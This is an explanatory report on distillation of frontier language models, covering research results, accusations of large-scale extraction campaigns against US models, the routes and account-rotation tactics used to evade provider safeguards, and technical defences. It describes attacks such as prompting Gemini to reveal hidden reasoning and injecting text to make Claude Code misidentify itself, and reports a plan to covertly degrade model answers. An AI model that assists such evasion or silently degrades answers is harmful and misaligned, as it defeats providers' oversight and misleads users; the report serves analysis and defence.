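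Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and that a little fine-tuning mainly changes how it presents that knowledge. LLaMA was pretrained on about a trillion tokens, and the largest imitation dataset was 0.015% of that size. They advised open-weight developers to build better base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not yet fine-tuned.

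*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), a later paper by the Vicuna team, is somewhat more favourable to imitation. It compares models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks conversations out of ten.

| Model | Fine-tuning data (tokens) | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
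| Vicuna-7B, 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | Not known | 70.0 | 7.94 |

When trained on only 3,000 conversations, Vicuna closed 62% of the gap between LLaMA and GPT-3.5 on MT-Bench but only 6% of the gap on MMLU. When trained on the full set, it closed 63% of the MT-Bench gap and 34% of the MMLU gap. Gudibande and colleagues had found no gain on MMLU from similar data, perhaps because they trained their models differently. Both sets of results suggest that a student model can pick up style from very little data but needs much more to gain knowledge, if it gains any.

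Gudibande and colleagues also pointed out that their methods were simple. For example, they trained only on answers and did not use ChatGPT to grade the student model's outputs.

### Reasoning traces, agent transcripts and grades

Student models in 2023 learned mostly from finished answers. Newer models write a reasoning trace before answering, so a student can also learn from the steps that lead to the answer. DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights on its 800,000 examples, most of which included such traces. The examples average about 5,400 tokens, so the whole set has about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly a thousand times as many as Alpaca's. At Claude Opus 5.5's batch price, that much text would cost about $43,000, not counting rejected answers.

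DeepSeek also tried training a 32-billion-weight model directly with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, reports that this model solved 47.0% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, on the first attempt, compared with 72.6% for the model trained on R1's outputs.

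*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) offers an explanation, based on a test that gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A small model trained on R1's outputs consistently solved more problems than its base model. The paper argues that distillation adds new ways of reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning mostly improves a model's use of those it already has. If so, distilled models can learn more than the style that Gudibande and colleagues saw their models copy, though the finding concerns mathematics and similar fields, where a developer can discard wrong answers automatically.

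OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning or replace it with summaries. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested what a student model can still learn from the summaries by training a 3-billion-weight Llama model on mathematics. When trained only on questions and answers, the student solved 3.4% of the school arithmetic problems in the GSM8K test set. When the training data also included reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, it solved between 52% and 55%. The gain was much smaller on harder problems, from 11% to between 12% and 16%. The student had solved under 1% of the GSM8K problems before this training, so part of the large gain may have come from learning to write out its working.

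Training a student model on incomplete reasoning can also be worse than training it on none. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a model to carry out tasks on websites by copying a teacher's actions and reasoning. The student completed 41.5% of the test tasks when trained with the full reasoning and 33.6% when trained on the actions alone. When the researchers cut off each passage of reasoning after 500 characters, the student completed 31.0%, perhaps because it learned to stop reasoning partway through. For this kind of task, hiding the reasoning makes copying less effective, but a student can still learn a great deal from the actions alone.

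A coding agent's transcript records such actions, along with the files the agent read and the errors it met. The provider can't hide them as easily as it can hide reasoning, because they happen on the user's machine. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 5,000 examples from Claude Fable 5 coding sessions that someone had posted online, much as ChatGPT users had earlier posted their conversations. On two coding tests, this model did far better than one trained on outputs from Qwen3.8-Max, a strong model from its own family. Wang trained each model only once, and scores swung widely during training, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

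A teacher can also grade the student's answers. DeepSeek had its own V3 model compare pairs of answers to the same question, four times per pair, and kept the 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. It used them to train a reward model, which then scored answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader too.

Grading is hard to prevent by limiting what a model shows, because someone copying the model needs only a short judgement from it. But grading takes many requests. DeepSeek's 66,000 pairs required at least 264,000 judgements, which would be tedious to collect through a chat window but easy through an API.

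### Where teacher outputs enter training

Developers train a modern model in several stages, and a teacher can contribute something to each.

| Stage | What the student learns from | What a teacher can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trillions of tokens, largely from the web | Text that people have posted online, or cleaned-up versions of existing documents |
| Mid-training | A smaller selection, with more mathematics, code and reasoning | Worked solutions and explanations |
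| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts paired with good responses | Answers, reasoning traces and agent transcripts |
| Reinforcement learning | Its own attempts, with a score for each | Problems, tests and scores |

A developer may train on a teacher model's outputs unintentionally during pretraining, because the web now contains so many. Developers are more likely to collect them deliberately for mid-training and supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model from a US research group, had 20 billion tokens, and an Interconnects essay describes ten times that amount as reasonable. According to the essay, much of the work is using a model to clean or rewrite existing data, which uses many tokens to produce a few good ones.

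Training on more of a teacher model's outputs does not always improve the student. Interconnects reports many cases in which outputs from a particular teacher unexpectedly made the student worse. Developers have to find out by experiment which data to mix and in what proportion, so a rival that obtains a million of Claude's answers would still have to run those experiments.

Instead of using another company's stronger model at these stages, developers can pay experts to write solutions, which costs more, or use their own earlier models. For R1's first fine-tuning, DeepSeek took reasoning from its experimental model R1-Zero and kept only correct solutions. People rewrote some of it in a more natural style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The resulting thousands of examples were enough to prepare the model for reinforcement learning.

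### Why reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts

R1-Zero had learned to reason without any such examples. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a base model on problems whose answers a program could check, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added the fine-tuning for R1. The base model may have seen other models' answers in its web text, but the reinforcement learning did not use a teacher's solutions.

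DeepSeek's method, called GRPO, has the model attempt each problem 16 times. A program gives each attempt a reward rᵢ, mainly for a correct answer, and the software compares it with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four attempts earn a reward of 1 and twelve earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

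A teacher model's solutions are a poor substitute for the student model's own attempts, because they don't contain the student's mistakes. If the student often drops a minus sign and the teacher never does, nothing in the teacher's text makes that error less likely. To unlearn it, the student has to make the mistake itself and lose the reward.

Using a teacher's solutions in GRPO creates a further difficulty, because GRPO multiplies each Aᵢ by the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. For a teacher's solution, the divisor is the teacher's probability, which closed interfaces no longer reveal. Even if the developer knew it, the ratio would usually be tiny. If the student gives each token of a 1,000-token solution 90% of the probability that the teacher does, the ratio for the whole solution is about 10⁻⁴⁶, too small to affect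 training.

Copying can still help reinforcement learning get started. If all 16 attempts fail, every Aᵢ is zero and the student learns nothing from the problem. A student that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 16. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises its success rate to 5%, that chance becomes 56%. Copying helps most on hard problems and for small models, which rarely succeed on their own.

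After that, the developer has to supply the computing power. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million attempts, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and 65,536 later. Interconnects points out that generating such attempts takes most of the computing power used in reinforcement learning, and that text from another company's model can't replace them. A copyist cut off by a provider therefore loses a source of demonstrations and a grader, but can keep improving its model by trial and error.

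Training on a teacher model's outputs can also produce a student that outperforms the teacher. Interconnects describes a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of Sonnet's lead to good distillation from Opus within the company. Gudibande and colleagues, by contrast, expected an imitation model's abilities to be roughly limited by its teacher's.

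## Distillation campaigns against US models and the routes they used

US companies and the US government have accused six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on a large scale. Almost all the published figures come from Anthropic. The accusers have described how the traffic reached the models, but not how much of it came through each interface, so it is hard to tell what withdrawing the API would have prevented.

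### The accusations

OpenAI complained first. Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without permission, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote in a memo to the US House select committee on China that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from. It also described networks of unauthorised resellers. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes a further allegation that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs "for distillation in programmatic ways". Neither report gives the number of accounts or requests.

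Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of a summary. The attackers told Gemini to reason in the user's language, and Google thinks they wanted to copy its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It blamed private firms and researchers around the world but named no company.

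Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies by name in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In a June letter to two senators, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

| Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts | Main targets |
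|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | "Hundreds" | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | Coding agents and their use of tools |
| These three together | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

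DeepSeek is the best-known of the four but accounts for less than 1% of the February total. Interconnects suggests that a small team was responsible and that many others at the company probably did not know.

The US government made its own accusation on 23 April, in a memo from Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* quotes the memo as blaming foreign entities "principally based in China". A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names all six developers and accuses them of extracting billions of tokens over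 millions of exchanges, beginning in late 2024 or earlier.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters about OpenAI's memo, nor did Alibaba immediately answer questions about Anthropic's letter. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander" in April, and in September its spokesman Liu Chang described the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development of AI. Neither reply addresses details such as whose accounts were used.

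### How Anthropic traced the accounts

Anthropic says it has high confidence in which company was behind each of the February campaigns. It compared network addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced the accounts to particular researchers. In Moonshot's case, request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

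The case against MiniMax is the most persuasive because Anthropic found the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and so could compare the requests with MiniMax's public product plans. MiniMax also moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A business using Claude in its products would probably have wanted to test the new model first, whereas someone collecting training data has good reason to switch immediately to the best model available.

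Outsiders can't check any of this because Anthropic has not published the logs. Anthropic also had political reasons to publicise the campaigns. Its February post argues that they strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, and the June letter went to senators ahead of a hearing on AI. Anthropic's counts may still be accurate, but SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an online companion to a report from October 2026, calls them allegations that nobody has independently verified.

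OpenAI and Google support Anthropic's account of the practice, but not its numbers. The joint advisory is weaker confirmation than it seems, because it draws partly on the companies' earlier disclosures. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory refers to industry reports of large proxy networks and repeats the story of MiniMax's 24-hour switch. The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that they present no direct evidence of this, and being aware of a campaign is different from ordering it.

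Other evidence comes from Chinese models and research. Cheung reviewed dozens of papers published between 2024 and 2026 in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. In one, a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to say that OpenAI had created it. This is weak evidence of a deliberate campaign, since a developer can accidentally include such statements in training data collected from the web. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the government found watermarks from US models in many Chinese ones, which would be stronger evidence if the government published its findings.

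Some of the papers openly describe distilling American models. Researchers at Xidian University, for example, collected eight answers per question from OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand. But these were academic projects that used old models, so they are little evidence of what the six companies did. One paper that Cheung cites as an attempt to hide distillation is actually about planting backdoors in models that several parties train together.

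### Teachers younger than their students

The joint advisory is unusually specific about which US models each company used, but its list for DeepSeek conflicts with release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. However, DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 existed.

| Models on the agencies' list | First public release | Could have helped train |
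|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7, previews of Gemini 2.5 | February to April 2025 | The updated R1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Late May 2025 | Only later versions of V3, in practice |
| Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | July and August 2025 | Only later versions of V3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | End of September 2025 | Only the last versions of V3 |

OpenAI did not use the remaining two names, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini (2024) and GPT-4.1 nano (April 2025).

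Later revisions of DeepSeek's models explain part of the list. DeepSeek updated R1 around the end of May 2025, and FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) mentions that some developers soon claimed the new version had drawn on Gemini. DeepSeek also kept releasing models under the V3 name until December 2025, so V3.2 could have learned from Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the agencies' dates still don't fit, because Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September and nobody could have distilled it by the middle of 2025.

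The agencies may have used "R1 and V3" to mean everything DeepSeek made in 2025 and given an end date that was too early. Or they may have listed every US model that DeepSeek's staff used, without establishing which outputs went into which training run. Either way, the advisory is poor evidence about the original R1, which started the dispute, because only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly one other model on the list were available in time for its training.

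The same problem weakens the agencies' criticism of DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million. They call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But the figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, which predates the data DeepSeek collected in 2025. Including the price of distilled outputs would not have changed the figure much either, since even R1's whole fine-tuning set would cost only about $43,000 at a recent batch price. The criticism is stronger if the agencies mean that DeepSeek avoided research costs that American companies had already paid.

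CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 US models on the list for Moonshot. The list includes Gemini 2.5 Flash Image under both that name and Google's nickname for it, "Nano Banana," and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both with and without "Thinking" added. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have run without an OpenAI account. The list looks more like labels copied from request logs than findings from a study of how Moonshot trained its models.

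The agencies' most recent allegation about Moonshot is that it used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The release dates allow for this. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July, so Moonshot would have had a few weeks. That is too short to pretrain a large model on Fable 5's outputs but long enough to collect them and use them for fine-tuning, especially if Moonshot had accounts ready in advance, as MiniMax apparently did.

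### Five routes to the same model

Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, so a Chinese developer has to disguise its location or go through a third party to use it. The joint advisory describes five routes.

| Route | How the developer uses it | What the US provider sees |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own API | Opens accounts under false identities | An API account |
| A cloud platform | Buys the same model from a cloud company | Traffic from the cloud company's customer |
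| An aggregator | Sends requests to a service that offers many companies' models through one API | The aggregator's account |
| A transfer station | Pays a grey-market proxy | One of the proxy's many accounts |
| Premium subscriptions | Buys them in bulk and shares them among developers | Apparently individual subscribers |

Aggregators can be ordinary businesses that customers use to compare models or avoid managing several contracts. Some can help hide distillation because, according to the agencies, they automatically obscure information about the user.

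A transfer station gets around restrictions by passing requests from a customer's software to the US provider through one of its own accounts and returning the answers. The provider never deals with the customer. SecureWorld reports that these stations charge a fraction of the official price, so they also attract people who only want cheap access. SCSP warns that using a transfer station does not prove distillation. A Chinese programmer who wants Claude's help with a website, for example, has few other ways to get it.

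This mixture of customers makes the traffic hard to sort. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The network spread its traffic over Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Blocking all of the network's traffic would have stopped the distillation but also cut off many ordinary, though unauthorised, users. Anthropic may not mind losing those users much, but it would mind blocking a legitimate aggregator's customers.

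Subscriptions are the most relevant route for comparing API and chat access, because subscribers use the provider's own products. The agencies say Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk to save money. According to SecureWorld, StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and balanced the load between them. Programmers had already shown with Codex that software can use a subscription much like an API, at a large discount.

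MiniMax's case shows that distillation can be hard to separate from ordinary use of a coding agent. The agencies list Claude Code among the company's sources of training data, but also say that its staff used Claude Code to write and analyse the company's own software. A single session can fix a programmer's bug and leave a transcript that the company can train on. MiniMax also inserted text meant to make Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product, perhaps so that a new model trained on the transcripts would not call itself Claude.

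Nobody has published figures for how the traffic divided between these routes, but the available evidence suggests that most of it went through APIs, at least until early 2026. Interconnects noted in February that Anthropic had not said whether the campaigns used the API, the chat app or Claude Code. However, Anthropic does mention its API and cloud platforms when it describes the proxy networks, and says it built classifiers to find distillation in API traffic. Toner (2026), who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillers typically use an API.

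If a provider withdrew its API, distillers could move the work they do through it to other routes. The agencies describe systems that switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, and that choose between routes partly on price. Withdrawing the API would close the direct route, the cloud platforms and the aggregators, and cut off any transfer station that depended on them. Subscriptions would remain, at least until the provider limited them too. Distillers would then have to buy more subscriptions and get less from each, which would make the campaign slower and more expensive but would not end it.

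A short delay before opening the API appears to do very little to prevent distillation. OpenAI delayed API access to GPT-5.5 by a day in April 2026. The agencies say Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from the model by mid-2026.

Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, draws attention to another route, in which developers buy conversations from third parties and need no access to the provider themselves. This is harder to stop than a direct campaign. Whoever runs a transfer station can read every request and answer that passes through it, and could collect them to sell. The buyer could not choose the prompts, as with Vicuna's data from ShareGPT.

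### Twenty-six exchanges a day

Anthropic's figures for Alibaba are the only ones with dates, so they allow a rough calculation. The campaign lasted 45 days and used almost 25,000 accounts:

28,800,000 exchanges / 25,000 accounts ≈ 1,150 exchanges per account

1,150 exchanges / 45 days ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

An ordinary user could easily match that. Someone who talks to Claude during the working day may send 26 messages, and a coding agent can make 26 model calls while carrying out one instruction. A provider that set its limit low enough to stop such an account would make its product useless to paying customers.

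A limit on each account controls a campaign's speed only if the operators can't add accounts. With 25,000 accounts and a limit of 1,000 exchanges a day, Alibaba's operators could have collected all 28.8 million exchanges in little more than a day. With a limit of 100, they would have needed 12 days. With a limit of 10, which few customers would accept, they could have kept to the campaign's actual schedule by using 64,000 accounts instead of 25,000.

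A limit raises the number of accounts a distiller needs, so its effect depends on how hard accounts are to open. The extra 39,000 accounts are a minor nuisance if a false identity takes a minute and a free email address, but a serious obstacle if each account requires a verified person and a payment card that nobody else has used. Anthropic responded to the February campaigns by tightening its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which people had most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts.

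Anthropic has not published how the exchanges were distributed across accounts, so individual accounts may have differed widely from the average.

| How the 28.8 million might have divided | Daily use of a busy account | Effect of a limit of 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly, with every account active for 45 days | 26 | None |
| Evenly, but each account lasts five days before a ban | 230 | Slows the campaign unless operators open accounts faster |
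| 1,000 accounts send 90% of the requests | 576 | Forces operators to spread the load over idle accounts |

The second pattern fits Anthropic's description of banned accounts and their replacements. Under that pattern, an average of only about 2,800 of the 25,000 accounts would have been open on any one day, each several times busier than the simple average. The agencies' advice also implies that some accounts stood out, because none of the signs they tell providers to look for would identify an account with 26 exchanges a day. Those signs are new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscribers whose use is out of proportion to what they pay, and traffic on the scale of a large company.

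The February figures show how misleading an average can be. Dividing 16 million exchanges by 24,000 accounts gives about 670 each, but Moonshot sent 3.4 million through only "hundreds" of accounts. Even 999 accounts would have averaged about 3,400 exchanges each, five times the overall average, and 300 would have averaged more than 11,000. Limits on individual accounts would probably have hindered Moonshot more than Alibaba, though that depends on how long Moonshot's campaign lasted, which Anthropic doesn't say.

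Counting exchanges also ignores their length. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, because coding agents handle long files and transcripts, and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens. On the same assumption, Alibaba's operators handled about 290 to 720 billion. If all of those were output tokens, they would cost $2.9 million to $7.2 million at Claude Opus 5.5's batch price of $10 per million. Alibaba could afford to pay full price, so its operators needed the disguised accounts mainly to get access. A limit on tokens would affect such long exchanges more than a limit on requests would, but it would also affect every programmer who uses a coding agent.

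If 26 exchanges a day look like normal use, the volume alone isn't enough to show that Alibaba was distilling anything. Thousands of programmers using Claude at work, against Anthropic's rules, could have produced the same average. The content of the requests and the links between accounts would distinguish a campaign. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but in a distillation campaign, variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

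A provider therefore has to compare accounts with one another, on its chat and coding products as well as on its API. Toner cautions that many ways of cracking down on distillation would also flag legitimate customers, and a company testing a new product may well send thousands of similar prompts. A provider also sees only the requests sent to its own models. StepFun allegedly drew on four Claude models and five GPT models at around the same time, so Anthropic and OpenAI would each have seen only part of the campaign. The agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see, but SecureWorld notes that the agencies do not specify who would organise this or what legal protection participants would have.

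## Technical defences against copying from outputs

A provider that can't reliably tell a copyist's account from a customer's can try to make its answers less useful as training data. It can hide the model's reasoning, reword replies, insert deliberate errors or change how the model picks its words. It can also mark the text in a way that later shows up in any model trained on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all hide reasoning, but researchers have tested most of the other methods only on small models. Nearly all these methods share a problem, which is that the customer and the copyist receive the same text.

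### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Providers that hide a model's reasoning typically have a cheaper model summarise it, and return the summary with the complete answer. Anthropic has done this by default since Claude Opus 4, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's report on ai.rud.is. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's summaries were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning, and that outsiders could recover the hidden text.

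A coding agent also writes remarks between its actions, such as what it found in a file and what it will try next. On Claude Fable 5, Anthropic uses a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to paraphrase remarks of 50 to 500 tokens more briefly. The company tested its defences by training base models on transcripts from real use. The defences clearly reduced what these models gained in agentic coding and cybersecurity, but results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them.

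The paraphrasing also inconveniences honest developers. *Fable 5 as an agent*, a post by a developer, reports that only the text ending the model's turn reliably arrived word for word. The explanation was in Amazon Bedrock's user guide but not in Anthropic's own documentation, and customers could not opt out. A program that shows users what an agent is doing, or searches its remarks for a particular phrase, may therefore be working from another model's paraphrase.

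Reasoning summaries still contain much of the information needed to train a student model. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with mathematics problems and a 3-billion-weight Llama model. They trained some students on the full reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5 mini, and others on approximate reasoning reconstructed from the summaries and answers available to anyone through the API. After further reinforcement learning, both groups performed about equally well. Students also learned from Gemini's summaries, but the team had no full Gemini reasoning for comparison.

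Reinforcement learning explains why the summaries were enough. In a similar experiment with an open teacher, a student trained on reconstructed reasoning at first did worse than one trained on the teacher's actual reasoning. The gap closed only after reinforcement learning, in which the student practised on problems of its own. The reconstructed reasoning only had to give the student a start on harder problems, even if it didn't match the teacher's.

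This weakens Anthropic's test, which measured the student models without further reinforcement learning. Anthropic's test has the advantage of using a frontier model's outputs on agentic tasks, while Javaheri and colleagues used small student models and only mathematics. Neither test shows how much summaries would slow a large developer copying a frontier coding agent.

### DistillGuard's test of nine defences

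*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared several simple defences under the same conditions. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, an open model standing in for a commercial one, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jiang collected the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. Each defence then altered the same set of answers before the student trained on them, so any difference between students came from the defence or from chance in training.

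The defences fell into three groups:

- **Paraphrasing.** Another model reworded every answer, at one of three strengths.
- **Deliberate errors.** The teacher replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of its answers with plausible wrong ones.
- **Withholding information.** The provider removed the working and left only the final answer or code, or cut answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens.

Jiang measured both the protection and its cost. For each benchmark, distillation effectiveness (DE) compares students trained with and without the defence:

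DE = defended student's score / undefended student's score

Distillation cost (DC) measures how much worse the teacher's answers become for ordinary customers:

DC = 1 − (defended teacher's score / undefended teacher's score)

A good defence has a low DE and a low DC. The benchmarks were MATH-500 (competition problems), HumanEval+ (short programming tasks) and MT-Bench (conversation).

| Defence | Student's MATH-500 (%) | Student's HumanEval+ (%) | Student's MT-Bench | Mean DE | Mean DC |
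|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 0.990 | 0.030 |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 0.978 | 0.034 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 1.012 | 0.070 |
| 5% errors | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 0.979 | 0.017 |
| 15% errors | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 0.962 | 0.052 |
| 30% errors | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 0.980 | 0.098 |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 0.811 | 0.311 |
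| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 0.986 | 0.046 |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 0.985 | 0.014 |

Of the 27 combinations of nine defences and three benchmarks, only one showed a large effect. Removing the working from the outputs cut the student model's MATH-500 score from 67.8% to 31.4%, a DE (the score with the defence divided by the score without it) of 0.463. In the other 26 combinations, DE stayed between 0.930 and 1.026. Many of these small differences are probably due to chance, since a score of about 91% on HumanEval+'s 164 problems has a standard error of about two percentage points.

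Paraphrasing the teacher's answers did not prevent copying, because the student could still learn from a correct solution in different words. It also broke some of the teacher's code, lowering the teacher's HumanEval+ score by 9% to 12%. Deliberate errors hurt customers more than the student. When 30% of answers were wrong, the teacher's MATH-500 score fell by 23.5%, while the student's fell by less than 2%.

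Removing the reasoning steps did not reduce the student model's programming score. Jiang suggests that a program contains its own reasoning, since each line is a step towards the result. A provider can't remove those lines because they are part of the product the customer paid for.

The mathematics result probably exaggerates the protection that commercial providers get from hiding reasoning. Jiang's defence cut the teacher's own MATH-500 score from 78.4% to 12.6%, a DC of 0.839. Deleting the working after a model has reached its answer should not change the answer, so the procedure may have damaged many answers too, and the student trained on the same kind of damaged text. A commercial model also reasons in full before the provider hides anything, and its visible answer usually explains the main steps, whereas Jiang's defence removed those explanations.

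DE can also make a useful defence look useless because it does not subtract the student's score before training. Suppose a student scores 64% before training and 68% after copying a teacher. A defence that eliminates the whole gain would return the score to 64%, giving a DE of 0.94. Jiang deliberately chose a capable student, as a real copyist might, but this left less improvement for any defence to prevent.

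The study used one pair of related models, and its copyist asked each question once and trained on every answer without checking any. A copyist who discarded wrong answers would make the deliberate errors even less effective. However, the defences might work better when the teacher and student come from different model families.

### False information and hidden degradation in Anthropic's products

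Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, revealed a feature that silently adds fake tools to the model's instructions. A rival that trained on such sessions might produce a model that tries to use tools that don't exist. Anthropic can add fake tools more safely in Claude Code than in the general API, because it knows which tools Claude Code really has.

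In June 2026 Anthropic planned to go further and make Claude Fable 5's answers worse, without telling the user, when a request appeared to be for developing frontier language models. Willison (2026) quotes the system card's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile".

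WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic soon apologised and replaced the hidden measure with a visible switch to Claude Opus 4.8. WinBuzzer describes the original measure as a defence against distillation, but the system card treated distillation attempts as a separate category and said that Anthropic's interventions against them would be visible from the start.

The episode still shows that covert degradation can mislead researchers. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is weak or the provider has interfered, so a published evaluation may misreport the model's ability. Visibly switching to an older model avoids this problem, but it also lets a copyist learn which requests trigger the safeguard and discard the older model's answers.

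### Antidistillation sampling

Antidistillation sampling tries to choose words that a customer can still use but that teach a student badly. Savani and colleagues introduced it in 2025. Before the teacher writes each token, the software uses a small stand-in student to estimate how much each candidate token would help a copyist's model. It then makes the helpful tokens less likely. Allouah and colleagues express the principle in this form, where v is the estimated value to a student and λ sets the strength of the defence:

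released probability ∝ original probability × exp(−λv)

Suppose the teacher gives a 60% probability to a phrase that begins a clear step and 40% to a vaguer one. If the clear phrase has a value of 1 and the vague one 0, setting λ to 1 changes the probabilities to 36% and 64%. Both phrases were plausible, so the teacher may still reach the right answer. But over hundreds of tokens, the solution becomes harder to learn from and sometimes harder to read, as in one example that ended by repeating the word "raiding" over and over.

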